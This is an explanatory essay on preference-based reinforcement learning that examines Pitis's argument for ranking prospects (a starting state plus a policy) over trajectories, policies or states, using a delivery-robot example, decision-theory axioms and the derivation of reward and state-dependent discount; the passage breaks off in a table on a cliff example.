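# What should preferences rank? Prospects, trajectories, policies and states in preference-based reinforcement learning

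## What a learner can be asked to rank

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. In the standard version, a designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead of a designer's reward function. A person, or a program standing in for one, reports which of two options is better, and the agent has to learn how to behave from many such answers.

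Comparing two options requires some description of them, and researchers have used very different ones, such as a recording of what a robot did, the rule it follows, or the situation it is in. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) argued that the familiar choices do not guarantee even the most basic consistency of preference without added assumptions. He proposed ranking pairs of a starting state and a plan instead, but conceded that people have no obvious way to state preferences over them. Judging that proposal requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and from decision theory, the study of how preferences and beliefs should fit together.

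### States, actions and reward

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer. From the West depot, it can take the road or the bridge. The road always leads to the customer, for a result worth 8. The bridge leads to the customer with probability 0.9, for a result worth 10, and to a marsh with probability 0.1. In the marsh, the robot can call for help, for a result worth 4, or push on, for a result worth −20. The East depot has the same two routes and the same four results, but from there the bridge is equally likely to lead to the customer or the marsh.

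The usual formal model for such a problem is the Markov decision process. A state s is the agent's present situation, such as being at the West depot or in the marsh. An action a is something the agent can do there. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. For example, T(West, bridge) gives a probability of 0.9 to direct arrival and 0.1 to the marsh. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that, given the present state and action, earlier events make no difference to what comes next. The reward R(s,a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s, though in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) it may also depend on the next state. The delivery robot receives a reward of 0 on the way and then 8, 10, 4 or −20 at the end.

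A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions that actually occurred in one run: West depot, bridge, marsh, call for help, rescue. A segment is a continuous stretch of a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

R(τ) = R(s₀,a₀) + γ·R(s₁,a₁) + γ²·R(s₂,a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts for 8.1. Small changes in γ can matter over long runs. Pitis points out that moving it from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant, endless stream of reward by more than 10 per cent. In his theory, the discount can vary with the state and the action, so it is written γ(s,a), and the weight on a reward is the product of all the discounts on the way to it. Delivery runs are short, and the example uses no discount.

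A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in every situation. The simplest kind, a stationary policy π, depends only on the current state. A more general plan, written Π (or Ω for a second one), may also depend on history. For example, the plan might be to call for help in the marsh after setting out from East, but to push on after setting out from West. This plan depends on history because the marsh is the same state either way.

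One policy can produce many trajectories because outcomes depend partly on chance. The standard aim is therefore to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over possible trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. From West, taking the bridge with a plan to call for help has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. With a plan to push on, the expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. From East, where both probabilities are 0.5, the expected returns are 7 and −5.

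| Plan | From West | From East |
|---|---|---|
| Take the road | 8 | 8 |
| Take the bridge; in the marsh, call for help | 9.4 | 7 |
| Take the bridge; in the marsh, push on | 7 | −5 |

### When comparisons amount to numbers

These calculations require someone to supply the numbers 8, 10, 4 and −20. In practice, good reward numbers are hard to write down. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and which may learn to cover the dirt up. Asking people for comparisons avoids the need to invent a scale. But an agent choosing between a sure thing and a gamble needs something very like a scale, so the question is when comparisons can provide one.

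A ranking of options alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two even gambles, one between options scored 2 and 4, the other between options scored 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the 5 becomes 10, the four options stay in the same order, but the second gamble now has the higher average. So the ranking has to cover gambles too. Decision theorists call a gamble such as a raffle ticket or a trip over the bridge a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over options that is itself treated as an option.

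Strict preference, written p ≻ q, means that a person judges p better than q. If she strictly prefers neither, she may be indifferent or unable to compare them. Pitis starts from four classical conditions on strict preference between lotteries.

The simplest condition is asymmetry, which requires that if p ≻ q, then not q ≻ p. A traveller who prefers the window seat to the aisle seat on a given flight does not also prefer the aisle seat to the window seat.

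Negative transitivity is less obvious. It requires that if not p ≻ q, and not q ≻ r, then not p ≻ r. Suppose someone is torn between a job in Leeds and a job in Lisbon. She prefers neither, and an extra hundred pounds a year in Leeds would not change that. Still, she clearly prefers Leeds with the extra hundred to Leeds without it. Her preferences break the condition (take p as Leeds with the hundred, q as Lisbon, r as Leeds without) because she cannot really compare the two jobs. Whether rationality forbids this is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, expresses doubt that an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

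Asymmetry and negative transitivity together also rule out cycles, and the traditional defence is stronger here. A person who will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a fee to swap C for A ends up with what she started with, minus the fee.

The third condition, independence, requires that if p ≻ q, then a lottery that gives p with some probability and r otherwise is better than one that gives q with that same probability and r otherwise. Someone who prefers the train to the bus should prefer "heads the train, tails a lift from a friend" to "heads the bus, tails a lift from a friend". Many people violate independence in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Offered $2,400 for certain, or else a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, they take the certain sum. Offered a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 or a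 33 per cent chance of $2,500, they take the chance of $2,500. The two problems differ only in a 66 per cent chance that pays the same under both options ($2,400 in the first problem, nothing in the second), so under independence it should not affect the choice.

The fourth condition, continuity, excludes infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes. It requires that if p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse. Many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny chance of being killed by a car. Continuity also matters for reward design. Wirth and colleagues give the example of cancer treatment, where a designer might want to assign the patient's death an infinitely negative reward. They observe that such a reward breaks the classic algorithms, so the designer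 must pick an arbitrary finite number.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that conditions of this kind are exactly what it takes to turn comparisons into numbers. A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four if and only if some function U, her utility function, assigns a number to every basic option z so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

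p ≻ q if and only if Σ p(z)·U(z) > Σ q(z)·U(z)

Here p(z) is the probability that lottery p gives to option z, and each sum is over the options its lottery can yield. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. If U represents her preferences, so does a·U + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

The proof idea also indicates how to measure utility. Say a person ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then find the lottery between those two that she considers exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives Cardiff a 3/4 chance, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The delivery numbers work the same way. If direct arrival over the bridge is worth 10 and pushing on through the marsh is worth −20, valuing a road delivery at 8 means finding it exactly as good as a lottery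 with a 14/15 chance of the direct arrival and a 1/15 chance of the marsh.

An agent that acts step by step also needs a condition about time, which none of the four provides. Pitis adds dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank continuation plans the same way before and after it takes an action. Before leaving the house, a commuter prefers "walk to the station, then take the early train" to "walk to the station, then take the late one". If she is dynamically consistent, she still prefers the early train when she reaches the station.

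### From answers to a reward function

The theorem concerns ideal preferences. Real people hesitate, misread the screen and contradict themselves, so learning algorithms treat their answers as partly random. Wirth and colleagues formalize this by replacing the reward function in the Markov decision process with a probability, for each pair of trajectories, that the expert prefers the first.

Most systems give that probability a particular shape, the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. In the form given by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it reads:

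P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

The probability that a judge prefers one run to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two runs with equal scores give a probability of one half. A direct bridge delivery (10) is preferred to a road delivery (8) with probability about 0.88, and a road delivery to a rescue from the marsh (4) with probability about 0.98. The unit of measurement matters here, unlike in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Dividing every score by ten leaves all the expected-value rankings unchanged but lowers the 0.88 to 0.55, which describes a judge with the same tastes who is much less reliable.

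A learner uses the formula in reverse, tuning the parameters of a reward function, usually a neural network, until the answers people gave are as probable as possible. In *TREND (2025)*, a robotics method, the teacher may also declare a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip. A clip's score is the sum of its steps' scores (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*), so judgements on whole clips yield an estimate of R(s,a) for single steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the estimated reward, new runs of that policy supply clips for new questions, and the cycle repeats. In the training of language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues use that term more broadly, to include feedback other than comparisons, such as corrections and verbal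 advice.

### The candidates

The Bradley–Terry formula works for anything that can have a score, such as a football team or a brand of soap. It doesn't specify what the two options should be. Pitis cites earlier studies that took preferences over actions in a given state (Griffith and colleagues in 2013), over entire policies (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag in 2011), over complete trajectories (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli in 2012) and over partial ones (Christiano and colleagues in 2017). Preferences have also been taken over states. Pitis himself proposes ranking prospects. A prospect is a pair (s,Π) of a starting state and a policy followed from there, or the random process that the two produce. For the delivery robot, the questions might be as follows.

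| Object | A question to a human |
|---|---|
| Trajectory or segment | Of these two recordings, one of a robot arriving by road and one of a robot calling for help in the marsh, which do you prefer? |
| Policy | Which rule should the robot follow, "always take the road" or "take the bridge, and call for help if you get stuck"? |
| State | Would you rather have the robot at the West depot or in the marsh? |
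| Action in a state | The robot is at the West depot: should it take the road or the bridge? |
| Prospect | Which is better, a robot at West that will take the bridge and call for help if stuck, or a robot at East that will take the road? |

Each of the six numbers in the earlier table of expected values belongs to one prospect. The prospect question above compares 9.4 with 8, which are in different rows and different columns. Comparing two policies from a known depot stays within a column, while comparing the two depots under a fixed policy stays within a row. Each recording shows one of the four results, 8, 10, 4 or −20, and the cells are averages of these results, so the recordings don't correspond to cells.

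## Why asymmetry can fail when the options are under-described

Pitis claims that preferences over trajectories or policies fail to satisfy asymmetry without further assumptions, even though asymmetry looks like the hardest of the four conditions on strict preference to break. His complaint is that a trajectory or policy leaves out facts that a sensible judge needs, not that people contradict themselves. Depending on how she fills in those facts, the judge can have good reason to prefer either option to the other.

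### What a recording leaves open

Two recordings show the delivery robot travelling from West to the customer, one by the bridge and the other by road. Judged by results, the bridge recording is better, 10 against 8.

But the bridge run had a one-in-ten chance of leading to the marsh, and the recording doesn't show what the robot would have done there. A judge who wants to know whether the robot chose well has to assume something about that. Pitis points out that chance has already settled everything in a trajectory by the time anyone judges it, so a run that risked a difficult region without entering it gives no evidence of how the agent would have behaved there. He adds that it is unclear whether to compare trajectories by what happened or by what could have happened.

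| How the judge reads the question | Bridge, arrived | Road, arrived | Better recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10 | 8 | Bridge |
| What could have happened, if the robot would have called for help | 9.4 | 8 | Bridge |
| What could have happened, if the robot would have pushed on | 7 | 8 | Road |

A preference between bare recordings cannot represent these readings. If we write "bridge ≻ road" whenever some reasonable reading supports it, we must also write "road ≻ bridge", and asymmetry fails. Asymmetry can fail even with a single recording. Suppose two robots make the same direct crossing and their recordings match frame by frame, but one robot would have called for help in the marsh and the other would have pushed on. A judge of choices prefers the first robot's run, 9.4 to 7. But the two runs are the same trajectory, so she prefers a trajectory to itself, which asymmetry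 forbids.

We could be stricter and write "≻" only when every reasonable reading agrees. That preserves asymmetry but violates negative transitivity. A slightly faster road delivery, worth 8.5, would beat the ordinary road delivery on every reading. But neither road delivery beats the bridge recording on every reading, and the bridge recording doesn't beat either of them on every reading. So the faster road delivery is preferred to the ordinary one, even though it isn't preferred to the bridge recording and the bridge recording isn't preferred to the ordinary road delivery. The jobs in Leeds and Lisbon follow the same pattern, which also keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from applying.

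### What a rule leaves open

Pitis gives a short counterexample to ranking policies. In a decision process whose states form two separate trees, with no path between them, policy π₁ is better than π₂ in one tree and worse in the other. Which policy is better therefore has no single answer unless we specify where the agent is. Knowing where agents usually begin doesn't solve the problem, because the preference depends on the agent's current state.

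The two depots can represent the two trees, since no delivery run visits both. "Take the bridge, and call for help if stuck" beats "take the road" 9.4 to 8 from West, but loses 7 to 8 from East.

A policy can treat the depots differently, which makes the problem less serious. "Bridge from West, road from East, and call for help if stuck" does at least as well as either rule from either depot. In Pitis's theory, an optimal policy is by definition at least as good as every other from every state, so if one exists, it stays optimal whatever the starting state. The reversals affect comparisons between suboptimal policies, but a learner spends most of its time working with those.

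Pitis also lists actions in a given state and partial trajectories as vulnerable. He gives no separate example for these, but the robot example covers both. Whether the robot should take the bridge or the road from West depends on what it will do in the marsh, because the bridge is worth 9.4 with one continuation and 7 with the other. A preference between two clips that stop after the first step, one with the robot setting off for the bridge and the other along the road, also depends on what it will do in the marsh.

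Bare states don't appear in his list, but the reasoning extends to them. Whether West or East is the better state for the robot depends on its policy. If it takes the bridge from either depot and calls for help when stuck, West is better, 9.4 to 7. If it takes the bridge from West, takes the road from East and pushes on in the marsh, East is better, 8 to 7. Leaving out the policy matters only when the policy could change which option ranks higher. West ranks above the marsh under any policy, because the worst policy from West yields 7 on average and the best policy in the marsh yields 4.

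### Noise and cycles are different problems

People also give opposite answers to the same question by mistake. A tired judge who prefers the bridge recording may press the wrong button one time in five. The Bradley–Terry model is designed to handle this kind of noise. The noise is compatible with asymmetry, because if we define the preferred option as the one she picks more than half the time, at most one of the two can qualify, and asking her repeatedly will show which.

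Repeating a question doesn't help when it is under-described. Suppose that every judge goes by the quality of the robot's choice, but half assume that it would have called for help in the marsh and half assume that it would have pushed on. The first group puts the bridge recording 1.4 points ahead and, with Bradley–Terry noise, picks it with probability 0.80. The second group puts it 1 point behind and picks it with probability 0.27. Together they pick it about 54 per cent of the time. A learner that treats all the answers as the output of one noisy judge will conclude that the bridge recording is better by about 0.14 points, which none of the judges believes. More answers would only make that estimate more precise. Telling the judges what the robot would have done separates the groups at once, so researchers can use it to check whether disagreement comes from noise or from a gap in the description.

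Preferences can form a cycle even when the options are fully described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. An agent prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and the other balls are equally good. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of its blue ball. Asymmetry holds between any two boxes, but transitivity fails. A failure of asymmetry is formally a cycle with two members, which may be why the two problems are easy to confuse. A longer description wouldn't remove the agent's cycle, because she can already see every ball. Policies can also form a cycle that more description wouldn't remove when they are compared by win rate, meaning how often a run of one beats a run of the other.

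### Is the description at fault?

Some philosophers would say that asymmetry can't fail, because it is part of what "strict preference" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers on preference usually treat it this way. If someone says that she prefers tea to coffee and also coffee to tea, she may mean tea at breakfast and coffee after lunch. In that case she has two ordinary preferences and has described them badly. On this view, the fault in the robot example lies in the description of the options, not in the judge's preferences.

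The encyclopedia gives a similar example from economics. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Economists have tried to account for this by pairing preferences over goods with "household production functions", which relate goods to the results a household can get from them. These functions are very hard to determine, so many theorists find it simpler to rank descriptions of whole states of the world.

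The objection is correct, and Pitis can accept it. He is choosing what preferences should range over, and an object that can produce contradictory answers is a poor choice whether we blame the preference or the description. But his wording is partly misleading. Saying that preferences over trajectories "fail" asymmetry suggests that the judge's preferences are defective. It is more accurate to say that a question about bare trajectories may not pick out a single preference. The learning algorithm has the same problem in either case, because it receives an answer but cannot determine which question the judge had in mind.

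A more practical reply is to supply the missing context by convention. Researchers could tell judges to consider only what happened, or to assume a particular plan for the marsh. Any such rule restores asymmetry, as long as it assigns each bare option exactly one complete option. The judge then prefers x to y only when she prefers the completed x to the completed y, and she can't also prefer the completed y to the completed x. Pitis allows for such conventions, but complains that the additional assumptions "are not always explicitly stated or analyzed". He defines one himself, which ranks policies by their expected utility under a fixed lottery over states.

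But the result can depend on the choice of convention. If a fraction w of the robot's runs start from West, then "bridge, then help" has an average value of 9.4w + 7(1 − w), or 7 + 2.4w. It beats the road only if w is greater than 5/12. A company could therefore reverse the ranking of the two policies by moving most of its robots to East, even if nobody's tastes changed. For recordings, one might assume that the robot would have behaved as well as possible off camera. Under that rule, every direct crossing from West gets a value of 9.4, even if the robot would have pushed on and its plan is worth only 7.

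"Judge only what happened" holds up better than Pitis's argument might suggest, because a reckless plan's bad outcomes lower its average score. Every direct crossing scores 10, however bad the plan behind it, but a robot that pushes on through the marsh also produces recordings worth −20. These make up one in ten of its recordings from West, so its average is 7, below the road's 8. The judge needn't think about the marsh while watching a successful crossing, because the marsh appears in other recordings. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, works in the other direction to score trajectories. He starts with preferences over prospects, derives rewards and discounts from them, and adds up the discounted rewards along each trajectory.

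This convention works only if judges follow it, which experiments on raters would have to test, and if the averages capture everything the judges care about. A well-known example about a mother and two children casts doubt on the second condition.

### The mother and the coin

A mother has one treat and two children. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to one of them directly. The usual reference for this example is Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, though Peter Diamond described a similar case in 1967. If giving the treat to either child has a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, so expected utility theory does not allow her to prefer the toss. Her preference violates independence, and *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*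 argues that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with it.

Her preference doesn't look irrational. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend the same preference in Diamond's version of the case by describing the options in two ways. If we list only who ends up with the good, the toss offers nothing that a direct gift doesn't. But when we list chances, the toss gives each person a half-chance of the good, while the gift makes one person certain to get it and leaves the other no chance. They suggest that a half-chance of a good can be worth more than half the good. For example, if the treat were worth 1 and each half-chance of it were worth 0.6, the toss would be worth 1.2 in total.

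The mother, like the judge who marks down a lucky crossing, cares about what could have happened. That suggests including what could have happened in the description of the outcome. "The elder child gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the elder child gets the treat because her mother chose her" are then different outcomes. If the first has a higher utility than the second, and likewise for the younger child, the mother maximizes expected utility after all. Similarly, "arrived by the bridge and would have called for help" and "arrived by the bridge and would have pushed on" can be treated as different outcomes.

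The outcome may also have to include some history. Suppose the elder child has won the coin toss. Since the mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat directly, it seems she should toss again. Bradley and Stefánsson, who take this puzzle from Machina, answer that a second toss would destroy the fairness of the first. If the mother tosses again whenever the elder child wins the first toss, the younger child's overall chance of getting the treat is three in four. Giving the elder child the treat now is fair because of the earlier toss.

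But if someone may describe outcomes as finely as she likes, she can excuse any pattern of choices. To limit this, the philosopher John Broome proposed in 1990 that we treat two outcomes as distinct when they differ in a way that gives a rational person a reason to prefer one, and as the same outcome otherwise. Fairness plausibly gives the mother such a reason. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) discuss Broome's principle and its rivals in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*

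The robot is a harder case. A customer with the parcel in her hands has little reason to care what would have happened in the marsh. An engineer deciding whether to send the robot out again has a good reason to care, but it concerns future runs, whose results she can count directly. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) distinguishes attitudes to uncertain prospects that help to define a person's ends from attitudes that only reflect the outcomes those prospects may lead to. An average over what happens is enough for the engineer if she dislikes recklessness only because it leads to bad deliveries, but she needs the finer outcomes if she thinks a reckless plan is bad even when it never does any harm.

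Broome's principle is also hard to apply to real people. Baccelli and Mongin endorse an objection by the philosopher James Dreier that a theorist may be able to rationalize someone's choices by inventing a preference she doesn't have. In that case, her violation of the axioms may be real. A rater who favours the bridge recording in the morning and the road recording in the afternoon might have changed her assumption about the marsh, or she might have stopped paying attention. Baccelli and Mongin prefer to rely on the distinctions that the person actually makes, though they admit that these can be hard to establish. People may not even understand the outcomes that a theorist has constructed for them.

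### The price of a fuller description

To describe what the bridge run risked, one has to specify the starting depot, the chances of each result and the robot's plan for the marsh. A starting state and a plan make up a prospect, and the environment determines the chances. A trajectory enlarged to include everything that could have happened is therefore a prospect plus a record of what happened on one occasion. Someone also has to tell the judge about the plan, because a camera can't record what the robot would have done. This removes most of the main advantage of recordings, which is that people can simply watch them and say which they like.

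The other drawback is that independence may no longer rule anything out. Independence compares lotteries that share outcomes, but if the label on each outcome names the lottery that produced it, no two lotteries share any. "The treat, by her mother's choice" isn't among the results of the toss, so the mother's attitude to that outcome doesn't constrain her attitude to the toss. Baccelli and Mongin say the condition then holds "vacuously". They quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who warned in 1975 that without constraints on how one interprets consequences "the theory becomes empty". As a result, a learner could not use what it had found out about the value of arriving under one plan to estimate the value of arriving under another.

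Some of the new options don't make sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over all lotteries on the outcomes, including one that yields "the elder child gets the treat after a fair toss" with certainty, but a toss with a certain result isn't fair. Pitis makes a related complaint about theories that require preferences over impossible trajectories, such as a chess game in which a player repeatedly makes the opening move e4.

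Redescription also does not always achieve what its defenders want. In Allais's problem, a defender of independence can relabel the gamble's 1 per cent chance of nothing as "nothing, with regret". Baccelli and Mongin, who use a version of the problem with different sums, object that this is incomplete, because people who take the safe option can also regret it when it turns out that the gamble would have paid more. When they replaced informal descriptions of regret and disappointment with worked-out theories of these feelings, they found that a theory could preserve the independence axiom or reproduce the choices Allais described, but none could do both. They recommend judging each redescription on its merits, and they find one for Daniel Ellsberg's paradox more promising.

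Besides asymmetry, Pitis came to doubt independence over trajectories, because people often consider counterfactual outcomes when they evaluate a trajectory. He reads independence as an "irrelevance of unrealized alternatives", which means that once one branch of a lottery has come about, the other branches shouldn't affect the ranking of what remains. A judge who marks down a lucky crossing violates this, because she takes into account what could have happened. She may give a single, stable answer about every pair of recordings, so that asymmetry holds, and still have preferences over lotteries of recordings that no expected-utility formula fits.

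Prospects work better for such a judge, because what she ranks already includes the marsh and the plan for it. But independence can still fail. If a coin toss decides which of two prospects to run, the toss isn't part of either prospect, and someone with the mother's tastes might care about it. Asymmetry over prospects also requires assuming Markov preference, which says that neither the time nor the route to the starting state affects the ranking. So every object in the table below requires some convention or assumption, and Pitis's case for prospects depends on theirs being easier to defend.

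| Object | What it leaves out | What restores asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trajectory | What the agent would have done if chance had gone otherwise | A rule to judge only what happened, or a stated plan for the other branches |
| Segment | The same, and whatever follows the clip | A rule to judge only the clip, or a stated plan for the other branches and for what follows |
| Policy | Where the agent starts | A fixed starting state, or a fixed distribution over starting states |
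| Action in a state | What the agent does afterwards | A stated policy for later steps |
| State | What the agent does from there | A stated policy |
| Prospect | When and how the agent reached the starting state | Markov preference |

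## Prospects: ranking a starting state together with a plan

Pitis uses a prospect (s,Π) to represent everything that could happen when the agent starts in state s and follows policy Π, which may be stochastic, and how likely each outcome is. The prospect leaves out only what happened before the agent reached s.

### Leaving out the past

The ranking of two prospects can depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a rescue crew has already pulled the delivery robot out of the marsh twice this week, and the company would lose its contract if it called a third time. "In the marsh, call for help" was better than "in the marsh, push on" on Monday but is worse on Friday, although both prospects start in the same state. Such reversals would break asymmetry for prospects too, so Pitis rules them out by assuming Markov preference, which means that neither the time nor the history affects the ranking.

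He gives four justifications of unequal strength. We could consider only choices at time 0, when there is no history, but then the theory would not cover an agent that keeps choosing. We could adopt preferences that already have the property, such as those of a standard Markov decision process, but this assumes the kind of reward function that the theory is supposed to justify. We could treat the assumption as a limit on the agent's design, since many agents, including the Atari-playing program DQN, cannot respond to earlier history. But the preferences of the company using the agent may still depend on the two rescues, even if the agent cannot remember them.

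The fourth justification is to build the relevant history into the state. Pitis starts with historical prospects, which pair a complete history with a plan to follow from its last state. Asymmetry is easy to accept for these because they include the past. He then groups two histories together if they end in the same state and the judge would rank every pair of continuation plans the same way after either one. Each group becomes a state of a new "internal" process, so any difference in the past that could change the ranking of plans becomes a difference in state. The marsh, for example, splits into at least two states, one where the company can still afford to call for help and one where it can't. Pitis mentions DRQN, a version of DQN with a memory, as an agent that implements this idea.

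Pitis warns that the construction may produce uncountably many states even if the original process has finitely many. That requires a continuum of actions, such as steering angles, because with finitely many states and actions one could list all the finite histories one after another. But the list may still be infinite, and a learner would have to discover which differences in history matter.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also builds states from the parts of history that affect preferences. Under its assumptions, an agent that looks only at these states can do as well as one that uses the whole history. But if history also affects which actions are available, the state has to record that too. For example, if a robot may call for help only twice a week, its state has to include how many calls it has made that week, even if preferences don't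 depend on that number.

### Comparing different starts

A robot at West can choose between the road and the bridge, but it can't choose to be at East. Pitis acknowledges that an agent only ever chooses between prospects with the same starting state. His theory still has to compare prospects with different starting states, because the bridge may lead to the customer or to the marsh, and averaging the values of those two states makes sense only if they are on the same scale.

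To allow this, he borrows the "veil of ignorance" from John Harsanyi and John Rawls, who imagined people choosing how to organise society before knowing their own place in it. Pitis imagines a hypothetical state from which an agent chooses between lotteries over prospects. He argues that the choice is not entirely hypothetical, because a designer can set the agent's internal state, including its beliefs about its history, but may be unsure which hardware state corresponds to which history. In his 2023 paper, Pitis describes the device more simply as adding an imaginary state before each of the two starts, comparing the resulting prospects, and then using Markov preference to drop the imaginary state.

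This comparison is natural for a delivery company, whose dispatcher might decide which depot gets the robot. But the grouping of histories doesn't settle all such comparisons. Suppose the robot scratched its paint on the way to the marsh, which loses it 1 point whatever it does next. Calling for help is now worth 3 instead of 4, but the ranking of continuation plans is unchanged, so the scratched and unscratched histories belong to the same new state. Calling for help from this state is better than another prospect worth 3.5 only if the robot has no scratch. The judge can avoid the problem by counting only the future, but this is an extra convention. In 2023 Pitis gave up Markov preference for agents that combine objectives with different time preferences, and left open how to put values after different histories on a common scale.

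### Seven axioms

Pitis then assumes seven axioms about strict preference. Four are the classical conditions of asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity, applied to lotteries over prospects. The table lists the other three.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Irrelevance of unrealizable actions | If two plans produce the same random process from a state, they are equally good there. |
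| Dynamic consistency | The judge ranks the plans for what follows an action the same way before and after the agent takes it. |
| Horizon continuity | As n grows, the value of following Π for n steps and then switching to Ω approaches the value of following Π throughout. |

Pitis doesn't argue for the four classical axioms, except to say that asymmetry is natural given Markov preference. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops the continuity axiom in a framework where the options are sequences of events. Without that axiom, each event has a list of rewards instead of a single number. An agent compares the first entries and uses later ones only to break ties.

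Under the irrelevance of unrealizable actions, instructions that a plan will never use do not affect its ranking. If the robot takes the road, it will never reach the marsh, so it doesn't matter whether its plan includes calling for help there. Pitis later dropped this axiom by defining a prospect as the random process itself, so two plans that produce the same process from the same state give the same prospect.

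Dynamic consistency requires preferences between plans to stay the same before and after an action, but not once the resulting state is known. This is because a plan for what to do after crossing the bridge can be better on average but worse in one of the states the robot might reach.

Horizon continuity ensures that the distant future eventually stops mattering. Together with dynamic consistency, it implies that if an optimal policy exists, some stationary policy is also optimal. Suppose Π is optimal. After its first step, restarting Π is at least as good as continuing with it, because Π is at least as good as any plan from any state. The agent can therefore repeat Π's first-step rule for any finite number of steps without doing worse, and horizon continuity extends this to using the rule forever. So if the states already contain whatever history matters, the agent can behave optimally without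 a history-dependent plan, although such plans are still needed to state the theory.

### Deriving reward and discount

Reward does not appear in any of the axioms. Pitis derives it from how much a continuation plan is worth before and after an action.

Fix a state s and an action a, and write aΠ for the plan "take action a, then follow Π". The four classical axioms give us a utility function U over prospects. We can use it to score each continuation plan Π in two ways:

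F(Π) = U(s,aΠ)

G(Π) = E[U(s′,Π)], where s′ is the next state, drawn from T(s,a)

F scores the plan before the agent acts. G scores it after the action, averaging over the states the action might lead to. By dynamic consistency, F(Π) is greater than F(Ω) exactly when G(Π) is greater than G(Ω), so the two scores rank all continuation plans the same way.

But this doesn't yet determine how the numbers are related. Cubing preserves order, for example, so this alone allows F to be the cube of G. Dynamic consistency rules out the cube, because a plan may itself toss a coin. Suppose G gives three plans the scores 0, 2 and 1.2. A fair toss between the first two has an average G-score of 1, so G ranks it below the third plan. If F were the cube of G, the toss would have an average F-score of 4, against about 1.7 for the third plan, so F would rank the toss higher.

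F and G therefore both represent the same preferences over lotteries of continuation plans, and both value a lottery at its average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that two such functions can differ only in their zero point and unit. So there is a number α and a positive number β such that

F(Π) = α + β·G(Π)

for every Π. These numbers may depend on the state and action that we fixed at the start, but not on the plan that follows. If we call them R(s,a) and γ(s,a), we have Pitis's main result:

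U(s,aΠ) = R(s,a) + γ(s,a)·E[U(s′,Π)]

This generalises the Bellman equation, which breaks a long decision problem into single steps and usually has a fixed discount. The reward is the part of the value that doesn't depend on what the agent does next. The discount converts differences in value between continuation plans after the action into differences before it. If every continuation plan is equally good, there are no differences to convert, so the discount can be any positive number. The proof doesn't require the discount to be less than 1.

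Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive a formula of the same shape from lotteries over finite trajectories in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), by adding one axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They consider their approach simpler, partly because finite trajectories are countable when states and actions are, whereas pairs of states and policies form a large continuous space. Since both approaches lead to a formula of this shape, the case for prospects over trajectories has to rest on whether asymmetry and independence are more plausible for prospects.

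### The Cliff Example

The extra freedom in γ(s,a) matters even in a very small problem. Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever. The cliff has three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. He assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to staying on the middle path and 50 to staying on the high path. He also assigns utilities to some routes that move down.

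We can try to fit a standard model with a fixed discount of 0.9 and one reward for each move. Pitis chooses rewards that give the right values for the best behaviour from each level and for alternatives that depart from it by one step.

| Route | Assigned utility | Fitted value, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
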